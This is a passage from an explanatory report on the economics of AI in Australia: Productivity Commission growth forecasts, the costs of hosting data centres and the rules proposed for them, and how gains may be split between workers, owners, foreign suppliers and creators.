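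Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, calls these remaining tasks weak links. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American economic growth has stayed near 2% a year since then, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. Computers solve equations almost instantly, but somebody still has to choose which equation to solve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

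The history of computing is a less reliable guide if AI can choose which equation to solve as well as solve it. Earlier computers sped up a fixed set of tasks and left the weak links to people, but AI developers are trying to automate the weak links too. Past experience with computers is good evidence against large gains from partial automation, but it can't be used to predict how long automation will remain partial.

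Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a growth model that includes weak links and allows AI to automate research. They find that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's on comparable tasks. Productivity on a task therefore grows faster once machines take it over, and such automation explains about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In the model, though, the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others.

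The result is close to the official forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The Commission's 4.3% is almost the same, although its formula leaves out research entirely. Leaving out faster science therefore makes an official estimate too low only if AI overcomes the weak links within the forecast period.

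Jones and Tonetti's conclusion depends on how quickly automation spreads. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Both results rest on assumptions about the speed of automation, and past data are a weak guide to that speed because they come from before AI could do research.

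Firms and public institutions may also need years to use abilities that AI already has. AI might find promising drugs in days, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, even though they consider the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think governments can reduce such delays, for example by finding out which drug tests computers could simulate. On this view, the speed of AI's gains depends partly on policy, so a forecast that assumes institutions won't change will be too low if governments reform them.

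### How far apart are the forecasts?

Researchers' estimates of when AI will automate most work differ by decades, and their growth forecasts differ accordingly. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies expect a century's worth of progress within a few years. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his own job to AI. It failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

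People who accept the same basic model can still reach very different conclusions. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in less than six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of their paper by the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by then, which would double the economy in under three years. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. At Treasury's 1.2%, output per hour would take 58 years to double.

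Benchmark scores cannot settle the dispute, because the best evidence so far points in both directions. AI has made rapid progress on work that a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on this work and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. If the gap persists, people will still do the tasks that limit growth, and estimates of a few per cent over ten years could prove about right. If it closes by the early 2030s, AI will be able to do most research and office work within the Commission's ten-year period, and the Commission's formula will no longer describe the economy it is meant to forecast.

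Tests on real work can show which of these is happening, because they record when people stop doing a task themselves. Epoch AI, for example, has removed basic chart-making from its tests. An earlier Claude model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

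## What resource costs do the figures leave out?

The Productivity Commission's A$116 billion is extra output, with no deduction for the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, the emissions and water use of data centres, or the higher power prices that other customers may pay. Replacing equipment is by far the largest of these costs. The environmental costs probably come to less than 1% of the forecast gain, so they do little to weaken the case for using AI. They matter much more to the decision whether to host data centres in Australia, because hosting adds far less to the country's income than using AI does.

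### What GDP misses

GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not subtract wear. A firm with A$100 million of computer chips that last five years must spend A$20 million a year to keep the same capacity, but GDP includes everything the chips produce. Net domestic product subtracts wear, which equals roughly a sixth of Australian GDP. If the extra capital in the Commission's forecast wears out at that average rate, A$19 billion of the A$116 billion will go on replacements each year, leaving A$97 billion. The A$19 billion is part of the A$55 billion that the extra capital has to earn, so it does not reduce the A$61 billion that comes from higher MFP. AI equipment goes out of date faster than office buildings do, so the replacement cost is probably higher.

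GDP also includes the electricity a coal-fired power station sells, but not the damage its emissions cause. Some of that damage lowers GDP decades later. According to The Point, the Intergenerational Report projects that GDP would be 1% lower by 2066 if the world warmed by 3°C instead of 2°C. But no forecaster could trace that loss to one country's data centres, and most of the harm from Australian emissions happens elsewhere.

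A data centre pays for its water, usually at a price based on the average cost of supply. If a city has to build a desalination plant to meet the extra demand, the new water costs more than the existing supply, and all customers share the difference. Electricity prices can also rise for everyone when a large new customer connects before new power stations are built. An increase of A$1 per megawatt-hour would cost customers on Australia's eastern grid about A$180 million a year. Most of that is a transfer from customers to generators, so national income barely changes even though households and smelters pay more.

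### How much power and water do data centres use?

Australia has 162 operating data centres and at least 90 proposed ones, according to the Climate Council's *Submission to Senate Inquiry into AI and data centres*. Only the United States has more under construction or planned, SBS reports in *The government has set out new expectations for resource-hungry data centres*. Companies propose to spend up to A$150 billion on them by 2030. Independent MP Monique Ryan writes in her opinion piece *We gave our gas away* (2026) that data centres' electricity use has risen by almost half in the past year.

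Data centres use about 4 terawatt-hours a year from Australia's eastern grid, roughly 2% of the total, and are forecast to use 12 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to figures prepared for the Australian Energy Market Operator in 2025. The Climate Council also expects demand to triple by then. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year. If Ryan is right, demand grew almost twice that fast over the past year. By 2050 data centres could take 12% of grid supply, according to New Kerala's *Australia Fast-Tracks Green Data Centres with New Water, Energy Rules* (2026).

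The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres worldwide had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity used. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The increase alone is nearly twice what Australia generates in a year. Australia's data centres account for about 1% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide.

The pressure on water is more local. Ryan reports a Sydney Water warning that data centres could use up to 25% of Sydney's drinking water by 2035. Melbourne Water has admitted that its demand forecasts leave out the largest new developments.

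Not all of this use is for AI. CDC, a data centre company part-owned by Australia's sovereign wealth fund, works mainly for government agencies and universities and is not involved in commercial generative AI. Its chief strategy officer, Jack Dan, complains in The Queenslander's *‘Narrow’ view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) that people assume every data centre hosts AI. Attributing all of the industry's electricity and water use to AI therefore overstates how much AI uses.

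Even that overstatement gives a cost that is small beside the Commission's forecast gain of A$116 billion. Suppose data centres use 8 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, and each megawatt-hour causes 0.6 tonnes of emissions, about the recent average for the eastern grid. That adds 4.8 million tonnes of emissions a year, which would cause A$480 million of damage at A$100 a tonne. Sydney uses roughly 500 billion litres of water a year, and a quarter of that would cost A$375 million at A$3 per thousand litres, much of which the data centres would pay themselves. Together these costs total about A$850 million, or 0.7% of the forecast gain. Valuing emissions at A$300 a tonne would raise the total to about A$1.8 billion.

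These figures are annual national averages. In a drought, a city short of water may have to restrict other users whatever the price, and a single project can overwhelm a regional grid. *“Bowen test”* (Hannam, 2026) reports analysts' estimates that one proposed data centre, costing more than A$30 billion, could use as much as a fifth of its state's power.

### Using AI does not require hosting it

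None of the inputs to the Commission's formula depends on where the AI models run. An accountant in Perth who drafts a letter with a chatbot saves the same amount of time whether the model runs in Sydney or Oregon. Chatbot subscriptions for every worker would cost about A$7 billion a year. If every AI data centre serving Australians were overseas, that money would go abroad and Australian firms would keep the rest of the gain.

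Conversely, an American company could train a model in Australia, using Australian land, water and power, and sell it to the world. Australian firms would get the same model at the same price as firms elsewhere, so they would gain no extra productivity from having the training nearby.

A rule that sent every new data centre overseas would therefore preserve most of the A$116 billion gain, provided that Australian firms could still buy AI at the world price. They might not be able to, because providers could serve their home markets first if computing became scarce, and a foreign government could restrict access for political reasons. Moving a data centre abroad also moves its emissions instead of preventing them. If the new site runs on coal, global emissions are higher even though Australia's own are lower.

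### What one data centre adds to Australian incomes

The difference between a headline figure and a cost-benefit account is easiest to see in a single project, such as a hypothetical foreign-owned data centre that costs A$1 billion. Its chips and servers cost A$600 million and last five years, while its buildings and power equipment cost A$400 million and last 25. Spread evenly over those lifetimes, depreciation is A$136 million a year. The centre adds A$250 million a year to GDP, pays its staff A$20 million a year and draws 15 megawatts around the clock. Its annual profit after wages and depreciation is A$94 million, which is taxed at the 30% company rate.

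| What the account includes | Australia's gain, A$ million a year |
|---|---|
| Addition to GDP | 250 |
| After the wear of buildings and equipment | 114 |
| After foreign owners take their profit | 48 |
| If the staff could have earned the same elsewhere | 28 |
| After emissions, at A$100 a tonne | 20 |

The centre's contribution to GDP is more than twelve times what Australia gains from it, and nearly all of that gain is company tax. If the whole A$150 billion pipeline consisted of 150 such centres, they would pay about A$4 billion in tax a year, and Australia's net gain would be about A$3 billion. They would also use about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity, well above the forecast for 2030, so either the forecast is too low or companies will not finish all the proposed centres by then.

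Australian ownership would keep the A$66 million of after-tax profit in the country, but only the part above a normal return would be a gain to Australia, because the investors could have put the A$1 billion into something else. The account also leaves out a few years of construction wages and any value in having the computers nearby.

The tax depends on the company reporting its profit in Australia. Ryan compares data centres with Queensland's three liquefied gas plants, which have exported more than A$125 billion of gas. In the eight years to 2023, the companies behind them paid less than A$1 billion in company tax. The comparison is reasonable for tax, because data centre owners can also deduct large early costs. It is weaker for resources, because sunlight, unlike gas, does not run out. The closer parallel is that data centres could raise power bills if they add demand without adding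 supply, much as gas bills on the east coast rose after exports tied the local market to world prices.

The independent senator David Pocock has proposed a 5% levy on data centre revenue, according to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. If the hypothetical centre had revenue of A$300 million, the levy would raise A$15 million, about half as much as company tax, even if the company reported no profit. Its weaknesses are that a centre making a loss would also pay and that owners could pass some of the cost on to Australian customers.

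The official estimates compared earlier, from the Commission, Treasury, the CBO, the OBR and the IMF, forecast output or productivity, as governments asked. None of them is a cost-benefit analysis. The federal government normally requires an impact analysis before it makes major regulations, so it could publish a fuller account, at least for hosting data centres, when it prepares its planned data centre law.

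### The case for hosting anyway

Income is only part of ministers' argument for local data centres. In an Australian Government statement, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said keeping this infrastructure onshore "strengthens our security, supports our startups and researchers". *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also cites resilience and the chance to supply computing to the region, and says Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment".

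Resilience is the most convincing of these reasons, because a hospital or bank whose systems run in Australia can keep working if an undersea cable fails. Speed matters for fewer uses. Light takes about 120 milliseconds to travel through a cable from Sydney to California and back. That could delay a fraud check on a card payment, but it makes no difference to someone waiting ten seconds for a chatbot's answer.

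Control over data depends on ownership as well as location. American courts can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, so an American-owned data centre in Melbourne offers only partial protection. A company like CDC, with Australian public ownership and mostly public clients, comes closer to sovereign control.

The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* argues that hosting data centres would also give Australia influence over AI companies. Those with a large presence there would have more reason to consider its policies, cooperate with its AI Safety Institute and support its defence and intelligence agencies. That is plausible, since a company with billions of dollars in buildings cannot easily leave. But a government committed to attracting investment may hesitate to use that influence, and Pocock dismisses the major parties' hopes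 of "leverage" as unrealistic.

Greg Jericho, chief economist at the Australia Institute, doubts the economic benefits. In The Point, he asks whether a data centre owned by a foreign company makes computing any more accessible to Australian firms. He notes that the Intergenerational Report says hosting AI training may strengthen Australia's access to models in some cases, but cheap access to computing may matter more in others. If the government required data centres to reserve some capacity for Australian researchers and firms, those researchers and firms would have access they could not otherwise count on.

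Hosting data centres also uses builders, electricians and land that could go into housing. If 1,000 electricians move from building homes to building data centres, the national accounts record the new work but not the homes they would have built. A cost-benefit analysis would subtract the value of those homes.

### Making data centres bring their own power

In March 2026 the federal government published its expectations for data centre developers, which include supporting the move to clean energy, using water sustainably, and investing in local skills and jobs. The government gives priority to proposals that meet these expectations, although they aren't law. The industry says it already meets many of them. According to W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres*, the industry body Data Centres Australia says its members' renewable energy purchases offset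 about 70% of the sector's use and have led to about 1.5 terawatt-hours of additional generation. The sector uses 4 terawatt-hours in total, and 70% of that is 2.8, so only about half of the purchased power would be new, and the rest comes from wind and solar farms that would have run anyway.

In July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised binding rules in a speech at the University of Sydney. Data centres would have to pay "their full share of grid connection", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, so that homes and businesses did not. National Cabinet, the meeting of the Prime Minister with state and territory leaders, backed the plan on 26 August. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, describe its main duties. Operators of large data centres would have to:

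- pay for new generation that adds at least as much energy to the grid as they take from it
- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- cut or shift their use when the grid is under strain
- minimise water use and pay for any new water infrastructure they need
- build where they do not crowd out housing and other uses of land.

The proposed rules apply to centres of 30 megawatts or more, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The hypothetical A$1 billion centre is below that threshold, so the rules would not cover it.

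A data centre can match its energy use with clean power over a year without running on clean power all the time. A centre that draws 100 megawatts day and night uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm of about 400 megawatts would generate the same amount, but only in daylight. After dark the centre would draw on whatever power stations were running, often coal and gas. This is why the draft rules also require backup, which International Business Times says can be batteries, pumped hydro or gas. Similarly, paying for a connection covers the cost of the wires, but not the rise in power prices if the data centre opens two years before its wind farm.

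Queensland and the Northern Territory, where governments own power stations, objected to the renewable requirement. Energy ministers backed it in July, agreeing that data centres should offset their demand with new renewable power in the same jurisdiction "unless the jurisdiction opts out", as quoted in MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*. National Cabinet then accepted what Mansour and colleagues call a more "energy-agnostic" approach. In the Australia Institute podcast *Will the data centre “boom” make us better off?*, Blackman (2026) describes this approach as a carve-out that will let data centres in the two jurisdictions run on coal and gas.

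The climate minister, Chris Bowen, had said the federal government could override unwilling states, but Mansour and colleagues doubt this, because the states adopt Australia's electricity law jointly and the federal government does not have the main say over it. The compromise kept all nine governments behind one framework but means higher emissions. Supplying the 100-megawatt centre from existing coal plants would cause about 800,000 tonnes of emissions a year, a cost of A$80 million at A$100 a tonne. New gas plants would cause about half as much. Developers will also have a reason to build where the rules are loosest.

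Some states are already acting. South Australia published plans for its own data centre law in June. New South Wales has said it will legislate to make the energy duties a condition of connecting to the grid, and its transmission company already applies several of them. The state has also asked its pricing regulator to review what data centres pay for water, so that charges reflect the full cost of supply. In November a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry went further and called for a moratorium on new approvals (Smith, 2026, *Inquiry calls for moratorium on new AI data centre approvals*).

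A federal parliamentary committee reached a different view. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was set up on 20 August, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*. Its final report in November supported both data centres and the training of advanced models in Australia. It recommended national standards for energy and water, and computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. In a 69-page dissent, Pocock called for a pause on approvals until strict rules are in place, and for a ban on gas as a main source of power. A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres was due to report on 16 November, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026).

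| Measure | Where it stands in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal expectations of March 2026 | in use as guidance, not law |
| National energy, water and land standards | consultation closed on 9 October, with a bill planned for early 2027 |
| Flexibility for Queensland and the Northern Territory | agreed in principle, not yet in legislation |
| National grid rules for large data centres | under development by the Australian Energy Market Commission |
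| New South Wales grid conditions | partly applied by the transmission company, with a state law promised |
| New South Wales moratorium | recommended by an inquiry |
| Joint Select Committee's proposals | more than 40 recommendations, none yet law |

The grid rules deal partly with sudden drops in demand, a separate problem from total energy use. If many data centres disconnect at once, they can destabilise the grid and cause blackouts. According to PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework*, the draft technical standards also start at 30 megawatts, and the commission calls its recommendations preliminary. The 30-megawatt threshold may change, because the consultation on the national standards, announced in PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, included a question about where to set the thresholds.

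### Ireland and Britain

Ireland had to write similar rules after its data centres had already expanded. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to its Central Statistics Office. For several years the grid operator connected almost no new data centres around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened connections, but a new data centre must now provide generation or storage that matches its demand and, after a transition period, cover at least 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

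The Irish terms resemble the Australian proposals, but Australia is acting while data centres use a few per cent of its power, rather than a fifth as in Ireland. That gives it more time to build new supply before data centres strain the grid. Ireland also collects a great deal of tax from technology companies, largely because they book profits from other countries there. Australia can't expect the same revenue from hosting data centres alone.

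Britain has leaned further towards encouraging data centres. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), covers the government's AI Growth Zones, where it offers developers faster planning and access to power, and a national planning route for the largest projects. The briefing discusses whether data centres need to be in Britain separately from their economic impact.

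## Who gains and who loses from the productivity that is forecast?

The Productivity Commission did not divide its national total of A$116 billion between workers, business owners and foreign suppliers of AI. The conversion from multifactor productivity (MFP) to GDP keeps workers' share of national income at 53%, so it assumes that average pay will rise as fast as productivity. Since 1991, real hourly pay in Australia has risen only about three-quarters as much as output per hour. AI has not caused widespread job losses so far, but young people in the United States and France are finding fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to it.

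### From output per hour to pay

Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If output per hour rises by 4.3% and the labour share stays at 53%, pay rises by 4.3%. If the labour share falls to 50.8%, pay does not rise, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

In the earlier office example, output per hour of labour rises by 25% whether all ten people produce more or eight produce what ten did before. In the first case, the firm still needs everyone and may have to pay more to keep them if other firms are expanding too. In the second, two people are looking for work and the other eight are in a weaker position to ask for a raise.

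Treasury's September analysis describes the favourable case, in which workers use AI to perform better and this "supports wage growth, labour's share of income and employment", as Switzer reports. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) weighs the jobs that AI replaces against the extra demand for labour that higher productivity could create, and calls the net effect uncertain.

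*Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time* (Jericho, 2026) argues that AI has to replace workers, because merely helping them would never justify the money companies are investing. The claim is too strong for firms that buy AI, since a very small gain in productivity covers the cost of a chatbot subscription. It is more plausible for the companies building data centres, which need far more revenue than today's subscriptions bring in.

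Customers gain if firms pass their savings on as lower prices. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains from AI and slightly fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, most of the gain will go to their owners or remaining staff, at least until competitors force prices down.

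### What if displaced workers do not find equal work?

Task-based estimates assume that people whose work AI takes over will do something equally productive instead. The Commission's inputs imply that AI will save 3.0% of all labour. Australia has about 15 million people in work, so that equals 450,000 jobs, although much of the saving would be an hour or two a week for each of many workers.

The table shows what the Commission's estimate would be if some of those hours were never worked again. Output per hour is 4.3% higher in every row.

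| Share of the saved hours that nobody works | Total hours worked | Extra GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | same | A$116 billion |
| 10% | 0.3% lower | A$108 billion |
| 25% | 0.8% lower | A$95 billion |
| 50% | 1.5% lower | A$74 billion |
| All | 3.0% lower | A$32 billion |

GDP still rises in the last row only because the Commission assumed that AI also frees equipment and office space for other uses. If everyone found new work but produced a fifth less in it, the gain would still fall, to about A$99 billion.

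A slow return to work costs much less than a permanent exit. If AI displaced a tenth of the 450,000 each year and each person took six months to find an equally good job, the loss would be about A$4 billion a year. Retraining and job-search help therefore matter most for people who might otherwise leave the workforce permanently.

The gain would be large enough to compensate the people affected even if a lot of work were permanently lost. If a quarter of the saved hours disappeared, the equivalent of about 110,000 people would be out of work. Replacing their wages at A$100,000 each would cost A$11 billion a year, out of a gain of A$95 billion. But the Commission's calculation includes no such payment, and without one those people would be much poorer, which the national figures would not show.

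### What has happened to jobs so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

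This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them. In occupations where people mostly ask it for help with a task, employment has been flat or rising, which is consistent with Treasury's favourable case.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 points after the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. That adjustment could remove a false effect, but it could also remove part of a real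 one, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

Remote work is another possible cause, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. They found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of working from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the 18-point decline shrank only to 15 points. The two studies count different things over different periods, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

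Even if AI caused the entire shortfall in young workers' jobs, the effect on total employment is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample, and just over half of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Their shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found this change in hiring in France. Since the end of 2022, firms have cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts have also ended, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

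Evidence of job losses from AI is even weaker in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

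The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people already in those jobs lost or left them about as often as anyone else. The American pattern is similar. However, the bank dates the increased difficulty in finding work from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published its first study of AI exposure and employment in July 2026. It scored 355 occupations for their exposure to AI and compared their employment growth before and after ChatGPT, using data from 2015 to 2026, according to The Daily Aus' *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*. Open Forum's *Risks and opportunities* reports that employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026,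 compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. An occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied.

DEWR's *The AI and employment in Australia report* calls these results "suggestive, not definitive". Unemployment was 4.4% in May, and young people's employment had mostly held up, unlike in the American data. Any job losses will probably fall more heavily on women. Men hold almost seven in ten jobs in the least exposed fifth but 43.7% in the most exposed, according to Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate*.

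All of these studies compare occupations with one another. If AI slowed hiring everywhere, or if people who couldn't get exposed jobs moved into other occupations, the comparisons would give a wrong estimate of its total effect. The studies also cover only the first few years, when most firms used AI lightly.

### Does productivity still reach pay?

The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for Australian journalists and performers, objected that the Productivity Commission's interim report treats productivity as the main driver of wages. MEAA's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity "trickles down" to real wages "increasingly tenuous". The Commission and Treasury hold that pay follows productivity over time.

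| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before 1991 | 43% | 41% |
| 1991 to 2026 | 56% | 42% |

These figures from Jericho give each side some support. In the earlier period, pay rose almost as much as productivity. Pay has kept rising since 1991, but it is about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with productivity. If workers received the same share of the gain from AI as they have of productivity growth since 1991, the Commission's forecast gain of 4.3% would raise real hourly pay by about 3.2%.

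In 2023 the Commission examined the gap between pay and productivity and traced most of it to mining and agriculture, which employ few people. In the industries where most Australians work, pay had stayed much closer to productivity. This weakens the claim that pay no longer follows productivity across the economy. It is less reassuring about AI, because mining became an industry with a great deal of capital, few workers and high profits, and AI could push parts of office work in the same direction.

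The link between productivity and pay could also weaken for some workers while holding on average. Suppose AI raises senior lawyers' pay by 10% and leaves junior lawyers' pay unchanged. Average pay in the profession rises, but that average excludes people whom firms no longer hire. The American evidence makes these uneven effects a more immediate concern than a general fall in wages.

Workers can also take a gain as time off. If they took all of the 4.3% that way, a 38-hour week would fall to about 36.4 hours, and GDP would not rise. Jericho quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, suggesting that AI could let some people support a family on three days' work a week. Hourly pay would have to rise by 67% for three days' work to earn five days' pay. At Treasury's 1.2% a year, that would take 43 years, even if workers received the whole gain.

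### Does it matter who owns the AI?

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, argued in a February 2026 speech to Australian business economists that ownership would decide who benefits. In the speech, *The macroeconomics of AI*, he compared two futures in which Australians use AI to much the same extent. They either own the tools and share in the profits, or rent them from foreign companies, in which case productivity may rise without raising national income.

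In *Sliding Doors*, another speech, Charlton illustrates this with a thought experiment from the economist Justin Wolfers. Someone receives an AI for Christmas that can do their whole job. If they own it, they can send it to work and keep the pay. If their employer owns it, they may have to find another job. If a foreign monopolist owns it, the monopolist can charge the employer just under the worker's wage.

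The amounts below are hypothetical. The job pays A$100,000 a year, the AI costs nothing to run, and the monopolist charges A$95,000.

| Owner of the AI | Change in Australians' total income if the worker takes an equal job | Change if the worker takes no other job |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | A$100,000 higher | none, but the worker has free time |
| The Australian employer | A$100,000 higher | none, as the employer gains what the worker loses |
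| The foreign monopolist | A$5,000 higher | A$95,000 lower |

The bad result in the last row depends more on the monopoly than on the owner's nationality. If a rival foreign company offered the same AI for A$5,000, the employer would keep A$95,000 of the saving. Charlton's August 2026 lecture, *Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI*, gives good evidence that such rivals exist. The strongest open models, which anyone can download, cost about a third as much as the leading closed ones, and on one large platform the two kinds had almost equal shares of use.

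Foreign ownership can make national income differ from GDP. GDP counts what an economy produces within its borders, whoever owns the equipment. National income subtracts the profits and interest that go to foreign owners, such as profits from foreign-owned data centres, and adds what Australians earn on their investments abroad.

Firms' subscriptions to overseas AI, by contrast, lower GDP and national income equally, because statisticians subtract them when they calculate GDP. The Commission's estimate includes neither deduction.

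Charlton estimates that Australians already spend A$5 billion to A$8 billion a year on AI, nearly all of it overseas, and that this could reach A$20 billion to A$40 billion within a decade. He says spending is doubling every year. At that pace it would reach A$20 billion within two years, so his ten-year estimate holds only if growth soon slows sharply.

Subtracting the future bill from A$116 billion leaves A$76 billion to A$96 billion. If foreigners also owned a third of the extra capital in the Commission's forecast, they would receive about A$12 billion a year in pre-tax profit, leaving Australians A$64 billion to A$84 billion. This calculation probably overstates the loss, because some AI subscriptions will replace other imported software. Also, if the bill reached A$40 billion, firms would probably be using AI far more, and gaining more from it, than the Commission assumed.

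Hosting the computers would recover only a little of the money. By Charlton's rule of thumb, about 5 cents of each dollar that customers pay a leading AI company goes to electricity, 10 cents to the data centre's buildings, cooling and power equipment, and 35 to 45 cents to chips and other computing equipment. The remaining 40 to 50 cents pays for engineers, software, new models and any return to investors. Many of these companies spend more on their next models than they earn from the current ones, so they do not yet make a profit.

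Charlton therefore wants Australia to build more of its own AI software, and asks firms to "lean Australian" when a local product is nearly as good as a foreign one. In the February speech, Charlton calculated that an extra half a percentage point of the world AI market would be worth $25 billion a year by 2030. That figure is revenue, and the gain in national income would be smaller, because Australian companies would have to pay for foreign chips and models and many of their engineers would otherwise have had well-paid work elsewhere.

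Australia can also lose more by using a weaker local product than it gains by keeping the fee at home. If a foreign system saves a firm A$1 million a year for a fee of A$200,000, Australia gains A$800,000. If an Australian system charges the same fee but saves only A$900,000 and takes A$150,000 of labour and equipment to supply, Australia gains A$750,000, even though none of the fee goes overseas. The local system would be better only if it cost less than A$100,000 to supply or improved with use.

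Danielle Wood, the Productivity Commission's chair, puts more weight on adoption. In Walker's interview *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia*, she discusses why the spread of AI through the economy is the "main game" for Australian policymakers, and why the companies that build the models might not get the profits. If competition keeps AI cheap, using it well will be worth much more to Australia than owning a share of its suppliers.

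### What happens to creators' incomes?

Writers, musicians and artists can lose income in two ways. AI companies may train models on their work without paying, and customers may buy the output of those models instead of commissioning new work. A task-based estimate counts this substitution as a gain. If a publisher replaces an illustration that costs A$500 with one that costs A$20 to generate, the publisher saves A$480, and the illustrator loses A$500 unless they find another client.

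There is little evidence yet of how large these losses are. In *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence across selected cultural industries in Canada*, Mehdi, Allen and colleagues found somewhat slower job growth in certain cultural industries since late 2022, but could not separate the effect of AI from earlier trends and other economic pressures. They also found that AI had more potential to help people in cultural industries with their work. Employment figures will miss part of any loss, because a freelance illustrator with half as many commissions may still count as employed.

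Licensing would return some of the gain to creators. Charlton says that creative work and data should be "licensed, not surrendered", and the government has ruled out weakening creators' rights as a way to attract investment. If AI companies paid Australian creators 1% of what Australians spend on AI, the payments would total A$50 million to A$80 million a year now and A$200 million to A$400 million a year within a decade, on his estimates. Shared among 50,000 creators, the later total would be A$4,000 to A$8,000 each a year.

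Such payments would be less than half a per cent of the Commission's A$116 billion, but they could add substantially to a freelancer's income. If foreign companies paid them, they would also add to Australia's national income, as exports do, minus whatever the companies recovered from Australian customers through higher prices.

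## What have governments done with the figures?

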